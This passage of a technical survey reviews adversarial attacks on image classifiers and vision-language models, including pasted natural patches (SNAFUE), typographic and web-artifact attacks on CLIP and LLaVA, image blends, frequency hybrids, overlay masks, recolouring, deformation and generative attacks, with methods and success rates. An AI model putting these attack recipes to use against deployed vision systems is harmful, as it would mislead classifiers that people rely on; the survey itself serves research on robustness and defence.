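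4. Compare every natural image with every synthetic patch by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Keep the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches, leaving out those for which the network puts the target class among its ten likeliest labels.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class, and retain the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

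The embeddings make the search practical by narrowing it to 300 candidates. Pasting every natural image into 50 photographs would take more than 13 million trials per pair of classes, whereas pasting only the candidates takes 15,000. The natural images need embedding only once, so most of the remaining computation goes into training the synthetic patches.

Each pasted image is 100 × 100 pixels and covers about 15% of a 256 × 256 photograph. The success rate is the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. The subtraction matters because the network already confuses many similar classes.

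Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches showed features similar to those that people had found by hand. The larger experiments covered two sets of class pairs. The first paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as a source, with the five classes that the network most often confused it with, as targets. The second paired ten items of clothing with ten traffic-related objects, because clothing is usually worn by a person and a car's vision system must not miss pedestrians.

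| Pasted images | Class pairs | Patches with a success rate of at least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten that SNAFUE retained | 5,000 similar pairs | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| The best of the ten for each pair | 5,000 similar pairs | 963 of 5,000 (just under a fifth) |
| Control: pieces of target-class photographs | Similar pairs | 10.4% |
| All ten that SNAFUE retained | 100 clothing-to-traffic pairs | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

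By a more generous count, the attack succeeded on all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, meaning that at least one natural patch produced the target label on at least one photograph. But ten patches and 50 photographs give 500 chances per pair, and Casper and colleagues had picked these pairs because the network already confused them. The same count is more informative for clothing and traffic, where it was 87 of 100 pairs. Even the 6.9% figure may be slightly too high, because ImageNet's validation set contains exactly 50 photographs per class, so the same photographs were apparently used both to choose the ten patches and to score them.

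Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Pasting a cat into an image of an envelope makes the network label it a carton, and pasting a young child into an image of a bicycle built for two changes the label to tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. Other associations seem to come from how the network represents images. It treats black-and-white birds like killer whales, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Some sets of patches have nothing obvious in common, while others clearly share several features, but it is unclear which of them matters.

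In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much such patches help people find flaws in a classifier. They planted 12 flaws, one of which made the classifier label images containing a fork as "cicada". For each of nine methods, they showed 100 people the pictures it had produced and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. SNAFUE and the synthetic feature-level patches were among the best methods, but no method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. A network's ordinary mistakes may be harder to find, because planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations.

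### What the control implies

The control patches were cut from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened at the same ratio as SNAFUE's candidates. They succeeded more often than SNAFUE's patches. An attacker who only wants the output "carton" would therefore do better to paste in part of a carton, but this would expose no odd association because the picture would actually contain a carton.

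The control is more useful for judging how strong SNAFUE's patches are. Even a patch that shows part of the target object, covers 15% of the picture and was chosen over many other candidates usually fails to change the original label. SNAFUE's patches reached the 50% mark about two-thirds as often as the control patches. If SNAFUE's patches really show something other than the target class, some unrelated objects affect the network nearly as strongly as the target object.

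The pasted images are not always unrelated to the target class. In one case, SNAFUE got the network to classify hippopotamuses as "Indian elephant" by pasting in African elephants. The filter in step 4 let these patches through because it relies on the target network's own labels. Casper and colleagues list this as a known type of failure but do not count how many of the 3,451 successful patches are examples of it. The 6.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that reach the 50% mark through a surprising association.

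In a 2021 control experiment, Casper and colleagues pasted whole photographs of the target class into other images and measured an average confidence in that class of only 0.0024. This is much weaker than the 10.4% would suggest, but they chose the target classes at random, used patches covering a sixteenth of the image, and did not screen for the best patches. The gap fits the results for clothing and traffic. Pasted natural content rarely overrides the label of a dissimilar object, but it can change the label when the network already separates the two classes poorly.

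Casper and colleagues found that screening more natural candidates improved the results, while performance was about the same with anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches. Some of the success may therefore come from trying 300 images and keeping the best. They did not screen random natural images in the same way, which would have shown how much the embeddings contribute. They also did not repeat Carter and colleagues' check with noise patches. For similar classes, such as photocopier and printer, a patch might therefore work by covering the one detail that distinguishes them.

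### When the "error" is not an error

When Carter and colleagues enlarged the baseball in the whale photograph, the network's answer changed from "great white shark" to "baseball". ImageNet's label for the photograph is still "grey whale", so an automatic score would count both answers as errors, even though the picture does show a baseball. A benchmark with one label per image cannot record both "grey whale" and "baseball" as correct.

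The usual assumption that an altered image keeps its label is much weaker here, because a pasted object is often large and recognisable. A stricter rule would count an error only if the original object is still visible and the network's label describes nothing in either image. The bee labelled "fly" because of a traffic light would count as an error under this rule, as would the corridor labelled "clean room" because of an igloo. The control's successes would not count if the pasted piece shows the target object. The hippopotamus with an African elephant beside it is a borderline case, because "Indian elephant" is the wrong species but there is an elephant in the picture.

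The order of pasting can also affect whether the result is clearly adversarial. Casper and colleagues reversed their best-known example by pasting a bee into photographs of traffic lights, and the network again classified the images as "fly". They do not claim that these images are necessarily adversarial. The network may have responded to the bee and confused it with a similar insect, as it might in any photograph of a small bee.

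A patch can resemble its target class even if a network gives it a different label when shown the patch alone. Casper and colleagues describe a synthetic patch that looks like a crane, and that the network labels as a crane when it fills the whole image. But its colours and texture resemble those of a pufferfish, the target class. Shrinking the patch to fit into a photograph may blur the crane's fine details while leaving the pufferfish colours. Casper and colleagues concede that a patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it resembles the target. They add that people notice such a resemblance far more easily once they have been told what to look for.

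Text offers a cleaner example of how to handle a changed label. Mu and Andreas studied a network that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. "The ladies are cooking" follows from "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This made the correct answer "neither", because the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking, and they scored the network against that new label. The network answered "contradiction". It had learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The large image experiments instead kept the label of the source photograph and used no independent raters to judge what the combined pictures showed.

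### Pasted text and logos

Text in an image can also mislead vision-language models, because they learn from web images whose captions often repeat the words visible in the picture. In 2021 Goh and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, labelled an apple as an iPod if someone had written "iPod" on it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder, so the attack is relevant to them too.

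Hernandez and colleagues recreated the weakness under controlled conditions. They trained an ordinary classifier on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training images. When they tested it on images with random, usually wrong, names, it labelled 58.8% correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text. Their method identified 300 neurons that responded to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the images with random names by 4.9 percentage points. A shortcut in the training data was therefore enough to produce the effect, even in a model that had never learned from captions.

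A typographic attack uses the name of the wrong class, so a defender knows roughly what to look for. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious material. They used CLIP to search CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, for images that look like graphics, and kept the top-scoring 1%. They checked 1,000 of these by hand and found that fewer than 2% were irrelevant. This gave them about 87,000 "artifacts", which they sorted into plain text, graphics containing text and graphics without text. They removed text that exactly matched a class name.

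The models' tasks were to identify a person's gender or age, whether the person was smiling, an aircraft's type, or the country shown in a photograph. For each target class, the researchers pasted every artifact at random places into images of the other classes, using only ten images per class, and ranked the artifacts by how often the model gave the target label. They then searched for the best position for the top artifacts, which was usually the middle of the upper edge. An attacker can do all of this by querying the model, without using gradients.

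To account for occlusion, which Carter and colleagues had addressed with noise patches, Qraitem and colleagues blanked out the region of each image that the artifact would cover. They kept the image in the test only if the model still labelled it correctly. Their attack success rate is the share of the remaining images that the model assigns to the target class once the artifact is in place. They computed it on images not used in the search, which makes it a fairer test than SNAFUE's.

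Success rates reached 90% with an artifact a tenth of the image's size. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without text. Combining text with a graphic brought the rate close to 100% in some cases. CLIP was the most vulnerable of the three kinds of model tested. LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to a language model, and SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but has a different training objective, did moderately better. Filtering the training data for quality helped only slightly. Larger versions of CLIP were more vulnerable to text, perhaps because they are better at reading it. Shrinking the artifacts or making them more transparent weakened the attack, most of all for graphics without text. Artifacts found on one model also worked on others.

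Some of what the search found is strange. Basketball logos pushed images of aircraft towards "Boeing", and the misspelling "J^P^N" pushed photographs towards "Japan". Other results, such as "KID" for a child and "Retirement" for an older person, are close to ordinary typographic attacks. The search also returned the logo of a company called Japan Cloud, even though it contains the class name.

Label ambiguity is a smaller problem here than on ImageNet for some of the tasks. A logo in the corner does not change anybody's age, so a model that answers "senior" for a teenager is wrong whatever the logo shows. In the country task, however, Japanese writing or the colours of the Brazilian flag are reasonable evidence of where someone took a photograph, and a person might use them too. The attack worked better on the tasks about people than on aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest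 this is because text often accompanies pictures of people on the web. The number of possible answers may also matter, because gender and smiling had only two options each, so any wrong answer was the target.

Research in 2026 treats pasted text as an established weakness and turns to physical objects and repairs. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests printed stickers against a household robot. It chose stickers partly because of SCAM, a benchmark of 99 vision-language models. SCAM found that typographic attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26% and that digitally added text has nearly the same effect as handwriting. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups web artifacts with typographic attacks and written instructions hidden in a scene. As a repair, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026)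 intervenes on the components of CLIP itself that encode words, without retraining the model. The idea is close to deleting text neurons.

Some newer logo attacks optimise the contents of the logo, as conventional adversarial patches do, instead of pasting in a natural image. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outline of an existing logo but optimises its contents and its position on the clothing to fool models that use both visible and infrared images. The result still looks like a logo.

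### The missing comparison with norm-bounded attacks

None of these experiments compares copy/paste and norm-bounded attacks on the same photographs, with the same targets and measure of success. Qraitem and colleagues argue that the two differ in kind, because web artifacts exploit correlations in the training data while adversarial noise exploits the mechanics of the network, but they include no norm-bounded baseline to test this. The published success rates cannot replace a direct comparison, because the 90% for web artifacts comes from tasks with few possible answers and the 6.9% for SNAFUE comes from a classifier with 1,000 classes.

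A fair comparison of SNAFUE with the noise attack would have to use the same network, photographs, target classes and number of queries for both. It could then measure how often each attack succeeds while people still give the original label. Giving both attacks the same ℓ2 budget would not make the comparison fair, because a budget large enough for a typical SNAFUE patch would also let the noise attack replace the object in the picture.

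In existing comparisons, natural images are much less effective than optimised patches. Carter and colleagues describe adversarial patches, whose pixels an optimiser sets freely, as far more effective than their own baseballs and noodles. SNAFUE allows a closer comparison because it tests synthetic and natural patches on the same network and the same pairs of classes. Between clothing and traffic objects, the synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one natural patch in 1,000 did. A patch of this size can evidently change the network's classification from cardigan to traffic light, but SNAFUE almost never found an ordinary photograph that would do it.

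## Experiments on blending two images and swapping their frequencies

A pasted patch leaves most of a photograph untouched. An attacker can also combine two images over their whole area, so that every pixel carries something from both. The simplest way is a blend, a weighted average of an image x and a second image z:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λz

The weight λ runs from 0, which gives x, to 1, which gives z. At λ = 0.5 the result looks like a double exposure.

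### How much blending fits inside a norm ball

The blend changes x by λ(z − x), so under any norm the size of the change is λ times the distance between the two images. If even one pixel is black in x and white in z, its value rises from 0 to λ, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits λ to 8/255, or about 0.031, for the whole image. If the largest difference between the images is half the full range, the limit is about 0.063.

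A blend with λ = 0.031 is 97% original image and leaves most of the budget unused. If the two images differ by 0.3 at some colour value, the blend moves that value by about 0.009, less than a third of the budget, whereas the fast gradient sign method would move it by the full budget. A blend also moves each value towards z's value at that position, whether or not that raises the loss.

Clipping uses more of the budget. The attacker moves each value in x towards the corresponding value in z until it reaches that value or has moved by ε. Wherever the images differ by more than ε, the result is x + ε · sign(z − x), which is the fast gradient sign method's formula with z − x in place of the gradient. But z − x has no particular connection with the model's loss, so there is little reason to expect clipping to work as well as the fast gradient sign method.

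If a network labels x and z differently, its label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so without a norm limit some blend always changes the label. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds where this happens by trying λ in small steps. It calls the images found there adversarial examples, but they often don't meet this report's definition, because a blend near λ = 0.5 may have no single correct label. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) uses half-and-half blends as training samples for an extra class that means "none of the above".

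Some classifiers also estimate how likely an image is under their training data and reject unlikely ones. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) tested such classifiers on blends of two real images. The classifier trained on handwritten digits reliably detected the blends. But the one trained on CIFAR-10 rejected none of the blends from 1,179 pairs, even though it rejects about a fifth of real test images at the same threshold.

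### Interpolation under a constraint

*Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (Schneider and Apruzzese, 2022) drops the requirement that the change be hard to see. In its example, a fashion seller alters product photographs so that a search engine mistakes the item for a famous brand's, while buyers see a more appealing picture of roughly the same product. The attack moves an original image as close as it can to a chosen target image while staying within an ℓ2 distance η of the original.

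A binary search finds the coefficient λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each step tries the midpoint of the current range and measures how far the result is from the original. If the distance is below η, the search continues in the upper half of the range, nearer the target. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. Seven steps narrow the range to less than 0.01. The published pseudocode swaps the two branches, but the measured distances, which average just under η, fit the order given here. A plain pixel blend doesn't need the search, because λ is η divided by the distance between the two images.

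The search is useful when the attacker interpolates in a latent space, such as that of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a code and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The attacker averages the codes of the two images and decodes the result. No formula then gives the distance from the original as a function of λ, so the attacker has to decode and measure at each step.

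Schneider and Apruzzese compared four versions on 32 × 32 images of digits and clothing, making about 9,000 examples for each target class. One version blended pixels and another averaged the internal features of the classifier under attack. The other two used an autoencoder, after first rebuilding either the original or the target from the classifier's features, which strips out detail that the classifier ignores. The classifier, a VGG-11 network, still gave the correct label this often:

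| What the attacker interpolates | Digits, η = 25 | Clothing, η = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 8% | 42% |
| Autoencoder codes, original simplified | 21% | 53% |
| Autoencoder codes, target simplified | 28% | 57% |
| The classifier's own features | 44% | 64% |

Pixel blending fooled the network most often, but the budgets were very large. They apply to standardised pixel values, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 budgets given earlier. On digits, the average blend was 24.7 from the original and 12.4 from the target. Since it lies on the line between them, it was about two-thirds target image, and answering "5" for a blend of one-third "2" and two-thirds "5" is hardly a mistake. On clothing, the target's share was about 42%.

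Schneider and Apruzzese also reject pixel blends, but for a different reason. Both source images stay recognisable, so a viewer who sees a transparent T-shirt over a shoe knows that the picture is artificial. Blending the two images' codes and decoding the result more often gives a single item with features of both, because the decoder is trained to produce whole objects. This method has failures too. One decoded shoe had a higher heel than either source, one garment was a dress at the top and trousers at the bottom, and pairs that differed a lot sometimes gave an unrecognisable smear. Rebuilding an image from its code also introduces errors, which use up part of the distance budget before the image has moved towards the target.

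Some of the decoded images look like members of the target class, and the network classifies these correctly. Schneider and Apruzzese judged appearance by inspecting examples, so the table does not separate these cases from real errors.

The choice of latent space also matters. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) started from pixel blends of two photographs and searched for images whose internal features lie between those of the two photographs. The results looked much like the starting blends when the classifier was an ordinary one, and were more meaningful when it was adversarially trained.

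### Low and high frequencies

An attacker can combine the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of another instead of averaging the two. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture.

Blurring separates the two. If L(x) is a blurred copy of x, it holds the low frequencies, and x − L(x) holds the high ones. Take a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. Averaging neighbours gives 0.5 everywhere, which leaves a remainder of −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3. Adding that remainder to an even grey row of 0.6 from another image gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, so the stripes of the first image now appear at the brightness of the second. Doing this for whole pictures produces a hybrid image:

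x′ = L(x) + (z − L(z))

People tend to see z from close up and x from far away. The Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, is a more exact way to divide the frequencies. The experimenter picks a cutoff, in cycles across the image, and combines the waves below it from one picture with the waves above it from the other.

### Which label does the network follow?

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) made hybrids from ImageNet photographs and scored an ordinary VGG19 network against both labels. They also tested the network on each half alone.

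| Cutoff, in cycles | High frequencies alone | Low frequencies alone | Hybrid, high-frequency label | Hybrid, low-frequency label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |

At a cutoff of 10 cycles, the network gave hybrids the label of the high-frequency image about 40 times as often as that of the low-frequency image. This overstates its preference, because the network struggled to recognise the blurred low-frequency image even on its own. In the last row, which is the fairest comparison, the network kept about 70% of its accuracy on the fine detail when it was combined with another image, but only about 5% of its accuracy on the coarse structure. The researchers thought the hybrids looked more like the low-frequency image. An attacker could use this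 difference between how people and the network see the hybrids, but would have little control over the network's output, because about 79% of the hybrids at 10 cycles received neither label.

Current vision-language models are more evenly divided between the low-frequency and high-frequency objects. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) built 1,200 hybrids from 16 classes and asked models to pick the best description from a list. Among the answers that named one of the two objects, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the low-frequency object 34.5% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 7B 52.4%. Prompts that another language model had optimised to shift these figures moved them by at most about four percentage points.

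*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and on people, with 1,680 hybrids and ten human answers for each. People chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, and no model chose it more than 61.0% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B reached 60.4%, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. The human figure probably depends on viewing conditions, since people favour low frequencies when an image is small or far away.

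The two tests differ too much to show whether vision-language models have lost most of VGG19's preference for fine detail. The 2026 hybrids took everything below 15% of the maximum frequency from the first image. At 448 × 448 pixels that is about 34 cycles, so the low-frequency object was much sharper than in the VGG19 test. The vision-language models also chose among 16 options, while VGG19 chose among 1,000.

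The scores leave out answers that name neither object, as is usual in tests of this kind. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes another weakness in the older tests of shape against texture: the "texture" taken from an object sometimes includes its outline. Frequency hybrids do not separate shape from texture either, because an outline is a sharp edge and so partly a high-frequency feature.

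The models usually put most of their probability on one of the hybrid's two objects. When Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues asked four models to name everything in the picture, the models often left one object out. Optimised prompts raised the low-frequency share to between 56.5% and 67.5%. A set of 32 trained vectors, added to the image inside the network, raised it to about 99% on the two models tested. Another set made the same models choose the high-frequency object 87% to 99% of the time, so the picture evidently still contains the detail needed to recognise either object.

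Two other tests in the same study also altered the whole image. The first used the amplitude of each Fourier wave, which is its strength, and the phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. When an image combined the amplitudes of one object with the phases of another, people named the object that supplied the phases 97.4% of the time, and every model did so at least 98.7% of the time. The second test put greyscale versions of three objects into the red, green and blue channels. People picked the object in the green channel 71.2% of the time, and the models picked it 45.9% to 60.9% of the time.

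None of these percentages is an attack success rate, because naming either object is defensible, as it often is with pasted objects. An attack needs a hybrid in which people see one object and the model reports the other. The amplitude swap is useless for this because people and models agree almost completely. Ordinary hybrids are more promising. If people choose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B chooses it 44.1% of the time, they must disagree on at least roughly a third of the images.

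### Swapping fine detail within a budget

Hybrids can come closer to the norm-bounded setting than blends if only the high frequencies are swapped, because the high-frequency part of a photograph consists mostly of small values. Swapping the low frequencies changes large areas by large amounts, and Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) point out in *LFAA* that this may take the image out of the norm ball.

Wang and colleagues tested the high-frequency swap as a targeted attack by replacing the fine detail in 1,000 ImageNet images with that of one picture of a bull mastiff. Across five networks, 21.4% to 41.5% of the images were labelled incorrectly, but only 0.3% to 6.1% were labelled "bull mastiff". ResNet101 made the fewest errors but produced the "bull mastiff" label most often. The swap is evidently much better at causing errors than at producing the dog's label, and some of the errors may come only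 from removing the original image's detail. The team then trained a network to generate the added detail, which raised targeted success but no longer used content from a benign image.

The best-known attack of this type also adds something artificial. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker with no access to the target, no surrogate and no training data. The attack, called HIT, has three steps:

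1. Draw a pattern p of twelve concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrink it, and tile it in a 6 × 6 grid.
2. Blur the photograph to keep its low frequencies, and subtract a blurred copy of the pattern from the pattern to keep its high ones.
3. Add the two parts, then clip every value to within ε of the original photograph.

HIT produces hybrid images whose perturbations stay within a norm bound. They are not combined-content examples, because the pattern was designed to disrupt networks and did not come from a benign input. On 10,000 ImageNet images that ten ordinary networks had all classified correctly, HIT caused errors 98.13% of the time on average with ε = 25.5/255, compared with 68.74% for the best earlier attack under similar restrictions. With ε = 16/255, the average was 88.67%, ranging from 70.3% to 98.3% depending on the network. Both budgets are well above the usual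 limit for ImageNet.

In an appendix, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues repeat the attack at the same ε of 16/255, replacing the circles with the fine detail of ordinary photographs. The average success rate fell to between 25.7% (for a robin) and 39.0% (for a densely textured plant). This is the most direct comparison of benign and designed content in any of the frequency experiments, and the designed pattern succeeded more than twice as often. But they tried only four photographs, picked at random. A search through thousands, like the one SNAFUE runs for patches, might find better ones.

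To measure how much the blurring contributes, they also added the circles to the unblurred photograph. This still worked 84.72% of the time, four points less than the full method, so most of the effect comes from the pattern. The attack works better when the pattern is dense and repetitive. ResNet-152 labelled three-quarters of the images it got wrong as "shower curtain", and real shower curtains often have similar repeating circles.

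HIT was much less effective against hardened models. It raised the error rate of three adversarially trained networks with feature denoising by only five or six percentage points compared with unaltered images, even after the researchers had enlarged the pattern to suit these networks.

### Geometric masks

Some hCaptcha puzzles, which websites use to tell people from bots, lay semi-transparent shapes over a photograph. In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) recreated these overlays as an attack, using circles, diamonds, squares and a knitted pattern. The attack's budget is the overlay's opacity, which acts like λ wherever the mask covers the photograph. An opacity of 19% can change a pixel value by up to 0.19, about six times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. As with HIT, the added material is a drawn pattern, not a second photograph.

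Jabary tested five image classifiers that can run on consumer hardware. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose first-ranked label is correct, fell by this many percentage points:

| Model | Circles, 19% opacity | Circles, 43% | Circles, 66% | Knitted pattern, 66% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 13.0 | 51.2 | 69.2 | 18.0 |
| EVA01 | 7.2 | 33.0 | 65.0 | 10.6 |
| EVA02 | 9.4 | 31.4 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
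| ResNet50x64 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 27.6 |
| ViT-H-14 | 5.8 | 48.2 | 80.2 | 8.0 |

The mask's shape matters as much as its opacity. At 66% opacity, the knitted pattern did less damage to ResNet50x64 than circles did at 19%. In a preliminary search on small samples, combining the masks with the fast gradient sign method generally gave worse results than using the masks alone.

Stronger masks also degrade the image. Jabary's quality score for the circles fell from 0.45 at 19% opacity to 0.07 at 66%. The score is a weighted sum of four similarity measures, but the printed formula treats a larger LPIPS distance as better quality, although a larger distance means the images are less alike. Testing whether people can still name the objects under the masks would be more informative, since a captcha is only useful if they can.

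## Experiments on recoloured, deformed and regenerated images

Besides adding patches, blends or masks to a photograph, an attacker can rotate, deform or recolour it, or use a generative model to redraw it. Researchers usually call these attacks unrestricted because no norm limits the change in pixel values. Nearly all of them have some other limit, though, and their success rates depend heavily on it.

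### Turning and bending

The simplest deformation attack rotates and shifts an image by each of a list of amounts and keeps the version with the highest loss, so it needs only the classifier's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues found that state-of-the-art classifiers were vulnerable to such changes, and that adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped relatively little.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that this exhaustive search finds more adversarial examples than gradient-based methods do. A gradient shows only how a small change in angle would affect the loss, so a method that follows it can miss the worst angle if the angles in between have a lower loss. The study also tested a finer list of 7,500 combinations, which reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the shorter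 list had missed little.

Exhaustive search is impossible once every pixel can move separately. With only two options for each of the 100,352 displacements in a 224 × 224 image, the number of candidates would have more than 30,000 digits. The best-known attack of this kind, stAdv, therefore uses gradients. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018).

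In stAdv, each pixel of the new image takes its value from a displaced position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the nearest ones according to their distance. A point a quarter of the way from a pixel of 0.2 to a neighbour of 0.8 has the value 0.35. Because this average changes gradually as the point moves, the attacker can compute how the loss depends on each displacement. The attack then solves:

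minimise over f: L(x_f, t) + τ · Σ ‖f(p) − f(q)‖

Here x_f is the deformed image, t is the target class, and the sum over neighbouring pixels is the smoothness measure described earlier. The weight τ sets the trade-off between a smoother deformation and a lower loss. Because τ does not cap the sum, an image that is hard to attack can end up with a rougher deformation.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tested the deformation attack stAdv on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and it produced the chosen wrong label every time. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested another deformation attack, ADef. It made a ResNet-50 misclassify only 55.7% of images, even though any wrong label counted as a success. The two tests used different images and attack settings, so the results do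 not show that either deformation method is better.

### Changing colour and texture

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, saturation measures how far the colour is from grey, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The attack shifts the hue of the whole image by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaves value unchanged, and tries new pairs of shifts until the classifier's label changes.

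An orange-brown pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a hue of 20°. Shifting the hue by 120° gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a green with the same HSV value. The largest change in any channel is 0.6, about 19 times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but every outline in the picture stays in place.

With only two numbers to adjust, the attacker has little control over which wrong label the model gives. Chen, Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified 88.0% of 1,000 ImageNet images after this attack. But when Bhattad and colleagues required a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

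Bhattad and colleagues wanted colour changes that were more believable and easier to control. Their first attack, cAdv, uses a colourisation network, which fills in plausible colours for a greyscale picture using a few coloured dots as hints. The attacker supplies the photograph's lightness, which stays fixed, and uses gradients to adjust the hints' colours and positions until the classifier gives the target label.

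Some parts of a picture can change colour more freely than others, as an umbrella can be almost any colour while a road is nearly always grey. To find the flexible parts, cAdv sorts the pixels into eight groups of similar colour and measures the colourisation network's uncertainty about each group. It then takes 50 hints from the original colours of the four groups with the least uncertainty. With fewer hints, the colours drift further from the original. With 500, it is hard to match the hints while also reaching the target label, and the colours often look unnatural again.

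The attack produced the chosen label on 99.78% of images for ResNet-50, 99.83% for DenseNet-121 and 100% for VGG19. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier had labelled all of them correctly before the attack.

In a side experiment, Bhattad and colleagues changed the colourisation network's weights and gave it no hints. The results looked unrealistic, but they showed which colours the classifier associates with a class. When the target was "golf cart", the whole image turned greenish, probably because photographs of golf carts usually contain grass. When the target was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue, though the car on it was still plainly visible.

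Their second attack, tAdv, transfers texture from another photograph. It represents texture with Gram matrices, which record how often pairs of features occur together in a trained network. If one feature has the values (1, 0, 1) at three positions and another has (1, 0, 0), their entry is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 1. Shuffling the positions of both features together leaves the entry at 1, so the matrix describes which features go together but not where they are. The attack changes the image's pixels to minimise:

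α · (difference between the two images' Gram matrices) + β · (loss for the target class)

The texture term is weighted most heavily, with α = 250 and β = 0.001. Bhattad and colleagues got the most natural results when they took the texture from the target-class photograph whose features were closest to the original's. The texture term also accounts for how much the image's own Gram matrices vary, which is meant to keep the picture from looking like a painting. The formula does not limit the size of the change under a norm, so the effective budget is the number of steps, which they set at 14. One 14-step round produced the target label 98.0% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the network, and three rounds brought ResNet-50 to 100%.

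tAdv resembles the combined-content attacks because it borrows from a second benign image. But the optimiser also adjusts the pixels against the classifier, so the added material is not purely benign. Both attacks also work on captioning models. In one demonstration, Bhattad and colleagues changed a single word of a caption to "dog" and left the other words as they were.

Natural Color Fool (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds a library of colour distributions from ADE20K, a collection of photographs of real scenes with every region labelled. The attack divides an image into segments, such as sky or grass, and recolours each one to match a distribution from the library for that kind of region. It then searches for the recolouring that best misleads a surrogate model. The attack can therefore use only colours that appear in ADE20K.

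In the test by Chen, Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 misclassified 91.4% of the recoloured images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 11.3%. The accuracy of ConvNeXt, a newer network, fell only to 41.4%. Realistic recolouring evidently works less well on some networks, even when the attacker has full access to them.

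### Generating an image from scratch

A generative model removes the need for a starting photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a conditional generator g(z, y), which turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into a new picture of that class. To get a picture of a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, they fixed y at 3 and searched for a suitable z. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

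- The classifier's loss for the target label, 8.
- A penalty on every number in z that moves more than ε from its random starting value. Without it, the search might always end at the same picture.
- The loss for the intended class, 3, according to a second classifier that was trained with the generator. This is meant to keep the picture looking like a 3.

Song and colleagues use the same linear argument that applies to pixel noise to explain why the search works. If the classifier's score depends roughly linearly on z, a small change to each of the m latent numbers can shift the score by an amount that grows with m. Their method also includes the norm-bounded attack as a special case. If the "generator" returns stored test images and the attacker adds a little noise to the output, the search becomes ordinary projected gradient descent.

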